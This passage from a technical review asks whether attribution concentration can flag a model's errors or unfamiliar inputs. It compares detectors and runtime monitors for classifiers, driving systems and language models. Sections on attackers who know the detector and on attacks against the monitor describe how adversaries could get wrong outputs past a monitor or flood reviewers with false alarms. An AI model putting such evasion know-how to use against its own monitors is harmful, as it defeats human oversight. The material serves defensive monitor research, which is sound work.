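Clipping exposes only the concentrated input. If ReAct works on a network, some unfamiliar inputs probably get their scores from unusually large activations, which is as close as any of these methods comes to supporting the hypothesis. But clipping would also lower the score of an input with large activations in all twelve units, so ReAct can work even when activations aren't concentrated.

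Pruning exposes both unfamiliar inputs because neither uses the usual units. The success of DICE therefore suggests that it matters which units receive the credit, but it does not show whether those units are few or many. FAST uses a similar difference to find ordinary mistakes.

ReAct applies the same threshold to every image, and DICE chooses its weights before processing the image, so neither method measures how concentrated the credit is for a particular input. One could test the connection by calculating the effective number of units for each input before clipping, then checking whether the inputs whose scores drop most have the most concentrated credit.

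### Results on later benchmarks

The methods have been less consistent in later comparisons. *RankOOD* (2025) reports average AUROCs across three image benchmarks of 0.833 for ReAct and 0.798 for DICE, compared with 0.839 for the model's plain confidence. Plain confidence also has the lowest FPR95, at 53 percent, against 61 percent for ReAct and 63 percent for DICE.

A test of GAIA on new networks is stronger evidence against a general rule. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a CIFAR-100 classifier pretrained on a large general collection of images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

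| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.821 |
| Energy | 0.855 |
| ReAct | 0.813 |
| DICE | 0.932 |
| GAIA-A | 0.813 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.640 |
| GradPCA | 0.940 |

GAIA-Z performed much worse than plain confidence. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six sets, with a low of 0.38, which means that familiar images tended to have denser gradients than unfamiliar ones on those three sets. In Chen and colleagues' networks, unfamiliar images tended to have the denser gradients, which counts against the hypothesis, but this network showed the reverse for some unfamiliar images.

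On a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z again worked well, detecting photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.834 for plain confidence. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that methods that look for abnormal behavior tend to suit networks trained from scratch, probably because the general-purpose features of pretrained networks suppress the irregularities. Methods that check whether an input resembles the training data, such as their own GradPCA, tend to do better on pretrained networks. GradPCA records the directions in which the network's gradients usually point for each class and flags inputs whose gradients point elsewhere.

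Both papers compared their own method with rivals, so implementation details may have affected the results. For example, ReAct's average AUROC on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 was 0.818 in Chen and colleagues' tests but 0.210 in Seleznova and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different sets of unfamiliar images, but that alone is unlikely to make a useful detector perform much worse than chance.

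Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers, for which gradient-based attribution is less well developed. A literature search found no 2026 benchmark that includes ML-LOO, GAIA, ReAct, DICE or LINe.

### Attackers who know the detector

ReAct and DICE can fail even when an attack targets only the classifier. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors of unfamiliar inputs flag such attacks on image classifiers. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

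| Detector | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| ReAct | 0.042 | 0.629 |
| DICE | 0.001 | 0.629 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.492 |

An AUROC near zero means that the detector almost always rated the attacked image as more familiar than a clean one. PGD keeps raising the wrong label's score after it has become the highest, which probably explains why any detector based on the final scores rates these images as so familiar. DeepFool stops near the boundary between two labels, and the detectors did somewhat better than guessing on its images. Mahalanobis distance caught nearly all the PGD attacks but missed DeepFool entirely, so an attacker who knew which detector was in use could choose an attack it would miss.

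Lorenz and colleagues also compared heatmaps of the image regions the classifier relied on before and after each attack. DeepFool barely changed the heatmaps of many images. But ML-LOO detected DeepFool well on CIFAR-10, which suggests that pixel-level differences can disappear in a coarser map.

Neither ML-LOO nor GAIA was among the 16 detectors, and neither method's inventors tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could search for an image that the classifier mislabels and that keeps the detector's score low. For ML-LOO, this would mean adding a penalty for wide interquartile ranges to the attack's objective. Each step would take thousands of forward passes unless the attacker used only a sample of the pixels, so the attack would be slow but not obviously impossible. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small changes to an image can alter its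 gradient-based attributions, and they warn that attackers can fool a detector and a classifier together when the detector is a second neural network.

GAIA-Z looks harder to attack this way, because a count of nonzero gradients gives an attacker no useful slope to follow. However, Lorenz and colleagues describe attacks that get around this kind of obstacle with a smooth approximation. GAIA-A is already smooth over most of its range, so an attacker might not need an approximation.

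In *DNN-GP*, Wang, Hu and colleagues did run this kind of test, on a detector that uses no attributions and instead compares an image with a learned dictionary of typical visual patterns. When they used the detector to guide the attack, only about 8 attempts in 10,000 fooled both the detector and the classifier, and most of those images were hard to recognize. But they attacked their own detector, so outside attackers might do better.

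## Could concentration work as a runtime monitor?

A runtime monitor runs alongside a deployed model and flags untrustworthy outputs. Such a monitor could use concentration instead of the kinds of scores that ML-LOO and GAIA use, but it would have to produce few enough false alarms, run fast enough, and provide information beyond the signals that the model already provides and that take less computation.

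### From activations to an alarm

The monitor would handle each output in five steps:

1. Record the activations of one layer while the model runs.
2. Compute each unit's attribution for the answer the model gave.
3. Reduce the attributions to one score, such as the effective number of units.
4. Compare the score with a threshold for that predicted class or type of task.
5. Accept the output, pass it to a person, or run a costlier check.

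The costlier check could be a stability test or, for a language model, a set of fresh answers to the same question.

Separate thresholds matter because normal concentration differs between classes. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 pictures as cats and 1,000 as boats, with 100 of the cat labels and 20 of the boat labels wrong. Every cat label rests on 5 effective units and every boat label on 20. If both classes share one threshold, concentration has an AUROC of 0.68 for finding mistakes. Within each class its AUROC is 0.5, so concentration adds no information beyond the label itself.

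### Setting the threshold

If developers have held-out outputs with known errors, they can pick the threshold that catches 95 percent of those errors. This requires many known errors. A class with 20 allows only one miss, so one or two unusual examples can determine the threshold.

Developers can also choose the threshold using only normal outputs, for example so that the monitor flags the most suspicious 5 percent of them. This sets the expected false alarm rate without any examples of failure, but it doesn't show how many errors the monitor will catch.

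Either threshold can go out of date. If the scores of normal outputs follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5 percent of them will flag 13 percent after the average rises by half a standard deviation, and 26 percent after it rises by a full one. Longer prompts, harder questions or retraining the model could cause such a shift. Adversarial training, for example, made input attributions more concentrated on every dataset Chalasani and colleagues tested. More alarms could also mean that the model is making more mistakes. To tell which, developers have to check a sample of recent outputs by hand.

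One response is to keep updating the monitor. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a collision-risk monitor for self-driving software that learns from signals passed between the software's modules, not from attributions. A second component searches for simulated drives on which the monitor is likely to be wrong, and the monitor then trains on them. At a target false alarm rate of 5 percent per frame, the monitor caught more of the dangerous cases than the best alternative, by 15 percentage points in one scenario and 24 in another. Each check took only 6.26 milliseconds of processor time.

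### How many alarms would be right

Most of the arithmetic steps that Zhao and colleagues flagged using attribution graphs were correct. Their method caught 95 percent of wrong steps but also flagged 37.09 percent of correct ones. At those rates, a monitor checking 10,000 reasoning steps, 2 percent of them wrong, would flag 190 wrong steps and about 3,635 correct ones.

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Total |
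|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 3,635 | 3,825 |
| Accepted | 10 | 6,165 | 6,175 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in twenty is right. A person reviewing the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.9 percent for half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate.

Only 0.16 percent of the accepted steps are wrong, compared with 2 percent of all steps. The monitor could therefore work as a first filter for an automatic second check, which would run on 38 percent of the steps instead of all of them. If the second check flagged 90 percent of the wrong steps it received and 5 percent of the correct ones, 353 alarms would remain, and 171 of them, nearly half, would be right. These rates are hypothetical, and they would be hard to reach if both checks tended to fail on the same steps.

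### The cost of computing attributions

The added time depends mainly on how many times the network has to run. The table's times are estimates based on 20 milliseconds per forward or backward pass, with passes run one after another. The counts exclude the pass that produced the answer.

| Method | Extra passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 backward | 0.02 seconds |
| Conductance with ten steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | 0.4 seconds |
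| Attribution graph with 4,096 features | About 4,096 backward | 82 seconds |
| Ablation of 5,484 filters | 5,484 forward | 110 seconds |
| Ablation of 239,616 neurons | 239,616 forward | 80 minutes |

At this rate, building a graph for each of the 10,000 reasoning steps would take more than nine days. Running many passes in parallel would shorten the wait but barely reduce the computation. Only the first two methods look practical for checking every output, and one of them, gradient times activation, misses units whose effect has leveled off. The graphs have the best evidence for detecting faulty reasoning, but they would have to be saved for the second check.

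### Cheaper rivals

A concentration monitor also competes with monitors that need no attributions. The simplest uses the model's confidence, but small networks trained on the model's internal signals usually do better.

One of these is Gnosis, which Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained to predict whether a language model's answer is correct (*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*). It has about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. It compresses the final layer's hidden states and all the attention maps to a fixed size, so its running time hardly depends on the length of the answer. The table gives AUROCs for answers by Qwen3 1.7B. The reward model is a separate network with 8 billion parameters, trained to score answers.

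| Method | Competition math | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Simple probe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis took 25 milliseconds per answer whether the length limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while the reward model took 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher one. Gnosis didn't always score highest, getting 0.85 on math answers by the larger gpt-oss-20B, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

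Gnosis extracts features from each attention map, including entropy and other measures of how widely the attention spreads. Like van Dijk's probe, it can treat narrow attention as a warning sign in some heads but not in others, whereas a single concentration score has to treat it the same way for every input.

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines token probabilities, entropy and hidden states from a single answer to detect unsupported answers. When Llama3-8B answered questions about a passage, it reached an AUROC of 0.839 on SQuAD and 0.893 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.732 and 0.723 for entropy alone. HaluNet added 0.124 seconds to the roughly 98 seconds needed to generate 100 answers. A method that compares several answers to each question scored 0.772 and 0.779 and took over 800 seconds.

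In a separate check, people reviewed 300 answers and found that 96.5 percent of the fifth HaluNet rated riskiest were wrong. But nearly half of all the answers were wrong, so that percentage would be far lower in a system that rarely errs.

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support tool deployed at the bank Capital One. The tool withholds an answer when a small network that takes Llama 3.1 8B's activations as input gives the answer a low score. The network's AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a method based on output probabilities.

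| Answers withheld | Shown answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 14.4% | 94% |
| 29.9% | 95% |
| 52.0% | 97% |

Withholding 299 of 1,000 answers would remove about 65 wrong ones and 234 right ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first 144 withheld. Huang and colleagues accept losing the right answers because a wrong answer does more harm in their setting than no answer. Their monitor needs a second run of the language model, which took 221 milliseconds on average. Reading the activations at layer 16 instead of layer 32 cut this to 139 milliseconds with no loss of precision.

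High AUROCs for any of these methods can be misleading if length affects both the warning score and the correctness labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that such a shared bias consistently favors some methods over others. For example, if an automatic judge tended to mark long answers wrong, any score that rose with length would look like a good error detector. Attribution graphs have more features in longer texts, so graph-based scores are especially prone to this problem.

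### ThirdEye and other driving monitors

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested the best-known attribution monitor, *ThirdEye*, on DAVE-2, a network that turns images from a car's front camera into steering angles. ThirdEye makes 20 noisy copies of each image, computes the slope of the steering angle with respect to every pixel in each copy, and averages the results into one map. It then scores the map in one of three ways: by its average value, by its average change since the previous map, or by the error of a second network trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving.

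ThirdEye takes the highest score in each window of about one second, so it reacts to short spikes. It fits a probability curve to scores from normal driving in sunny weather and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. With one-second windows, a 5 percent false alarm rate means about three false alarms a minute.

Stocco and colleagues expected the maps to focus on the lane markings in normal driving and to become weaker and more scattered before the car left the road. This is the opposite of the hypothesis that concentration is a warning sign. None of the three scores measures concentration, however. A map with one pixel at 1 and 99 at 0 has the same average as a map of 100 pixels at 0.01. The alarm also sounds when the average is unusually high, although weaker maps should lower the average. This version still predicted 89 percent of the failures, so the maps change before a failure, but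 perhaps not in the expected way.

The first tests covered 349 failures in a driving simulator. Bad weather or darkness caused a third, and faults deliberately planted in the network caused the rest. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, later compared ThirdEye with methods that measure disagreement between predictions. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from random starting points, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. SelfOracle uses only the camera images and flags unusual ones. The table gives F3 scores, which combine the share of failures predicted with the share of alarms that are right and give more weight to the first.

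| Monitor | 2022 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 85 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 57 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Not tested | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | Not tested | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Not tested | 94 |

The ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle reversed between the two tests, although both used largely the same simulations. Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's frame rate and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold, so the ranking seems sensitive to details of the setup. In both tests, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle on planted faults, where the road looks normal and only the network is defective. The ensembles did even better on those faults.

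Stocco and colleagues had argued that uncertainty methods might be too slow for real-time use. In the later test, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. But ensembles require training several networks, while ThirdEye works with an existing one.

A trained network may make better use of attribution maps than a fixed formula does. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering model's error. This network predicted errors better from attribution maps than from the camera images. Such a network can learn where in the image attribution should be high, which a concentration score ignores.

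### Guards in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, including one for a safety monitor. That template covers recovery actions and three guards that check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues also review several confidence measures, including attribution-based confidence (the stability score that Jha and colleagues proposed) and methods that learn to estimate confidence directly.

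Under the templates, developers list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for it. For example, a developer might claim that a guard based on concentration catches 95 percent of errors. A test in which wrong answers had more widely spread credit would rebut that claim. Held-out data that no longer resemble the inputs would undercut it, as would an attribution method that misses important units. The developer would have to answer each defeater before the guard could support a safety case.

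### Showing attributions to people

A monitor that passes a doubtful output to a person could also show the attribution map. Whether this helps depends on the task. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 members of the public judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

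On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and the best heatmap raised this to 88.8 percent. But one heatmap, which highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier, helped about as much as the attribution maps. The benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the prediction.

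The results for dog breeds were worse. The confidence rule was right 81.1 percent of the time on ordinary photographs, and people did worse than the rule with or without a heatmap. Most people can't tell similar breeds apart, and they can't learn how from a heatmap. On attacked dog pictures, people did best when they saw only the classifier's confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, across ordinary and attacked ImageNet pictures combined, similar training images helped people more than any heatmap did. Accuracy was 76.1 percent with the training images and 72.1 to 73.9 percent with heatmaps. A monitor that defers to people might therefore work better if it showed them similar training images instead of heatmaps.

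### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor could try to change the attributions as well as the answer. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate how easily small changes to an image can alter its attributions without changing its label. These tests count how many of the most credited pixels stay the same, so shifting the attributions by one pixel can count as a complete change. On two sets of small images, the overlap after an attack was about 40 percent by the usual measure but over 90 percent when the measure allowed for a one-pixel shift.

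Kamath and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether concentration is safe from attack. A map whose credit shifts by one pixel can fail the usual test while its concentration stays the same. But the attacks they studied were designed to move the credit, and one designed to spread it out might succeed. They also found that attributions can cluster in one small region even when several parts of an image matter, so a concentration monitor could raise a false alarm without any attack.

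Research on uncertainty estimates shows what an attacker might want. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, describe two goals. An attacker can lower the model's apparent uncertainty so that the system accepts an output it should have sent for review, or raise it on many inputs to flood the reviewers. They measure exposure by the range over which an attacker can move the estimate:

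$$\max_{\delta}U(x+\delta)-\min_{\delta}U(x+\delta)$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty, $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is any change within the attacker's budget. The same formula works for concentration if $U$ is the effective number of units. A monitor might flag predictions with fewer than 5 effective units. If small changes to the input can move that number anywhere from 3 to 9, an attacker can get a wrong prediction past the monitor or make it flag a correct one.

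Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows this range for uncertainty, even though it wasn't designed to. It makes outputs harder to change, and it makes models less confident on ordinary inputs, which leaves an attacker less room to push the uncertainty up. This doesn't establish that adversarial training would protect a concentration score. According to Kamath and colleagues, it made attributions more stable on small datasets, but the advantage disappeared on larger ones.

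### A decisive test

The most useful test would measure whether concentration improves error detection when the monitor already uses the model's confidence, the input length and the predicted class. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran a test of this kind on other internal features. They studied one model that maps nearby lanes and another that plans the car's path. They trained monitors to predict large errors from the internal features, from information available outside the network, or from both. The outside information was the predicted lanes for the lane model, and the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command (such as "turn left") for the planner. The table gives the monitors' AUROCs.

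| Information | Lane map | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outside information | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The internal features predicted errors well, but adding them to the outside information brought no clear improvement. For the lane model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008. Comparing the internal features with only part of the outside information would have hidden this. When Advani and colleagues also counted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844, higher than the car's motion with the command (0.753) or the planned path with the command (0.815), but lower than motion, path and command together (0.900).

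They also found a case where a high AUROC was weak evidence that a monitor could spot errors. The driving command alone predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

However, internal signals can add information that output-based signals lack. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a language model's internal state contained more information about whether its answer was right than its stated confidence did. It also predicted which errors the model could correct, which output-based signals failed to do. Concentration might add information too, but only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

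For concentration, the comparison could start from a simple model of the probability $p$ that an answer is wrong:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2\ell+\beta_k+\gamma\ln N$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $\ell$ is the length of the input, $\beta_k$ is an adjustment for the predicted class or task, and $N$ is the effective number of units. If $\gamma$ is negative, answers that rest on fewer units are wrong more often than others with the same confidence, length and class, as the hypothesis predicts. A positive $\gamma$ would mean the reverse. Researchers would fit the statistical model with and without the last term on one set of outputs, then compare the two versions on another. They should also try a more flexible statistical model, in case errors are more common at both very low and very high concentration.

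For language models, the test set should include several answers to each question, so that a score can't succeed just by tracking how hard the question is. The baseline should also include answer length, which can vary even among answers to the same question.

The next step is to apply the fitted monitor to new tasks without adjusting its weights or threshold. This test matters because Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier, after training on Boolean logic, did worse than guessing on word problems. If $\gamma$ changed sign from task to task, concentration might still help a monitor trained for one task, but it couldn't serve as a general warning sign.

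Finally, researchers should test the monitor against attackers who know how it works and try both to get wrong answers accepted and to set off false alarms. They should report how many attacks succeed with and without concentration, because an extra signal can give attackers one more thing to manipulate.

A statistically clear improvement could still be too small to matter. In the example with 10,000 steps, cutting the false alarm rate from 37 to 30 percent would remove about 700 false alarms but leave 2,940, and only 6 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The test should therefore measure false alarms at a fixed detection rate as well as AUROC, and compare concentration with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as a small network that takes the hidden states as input.
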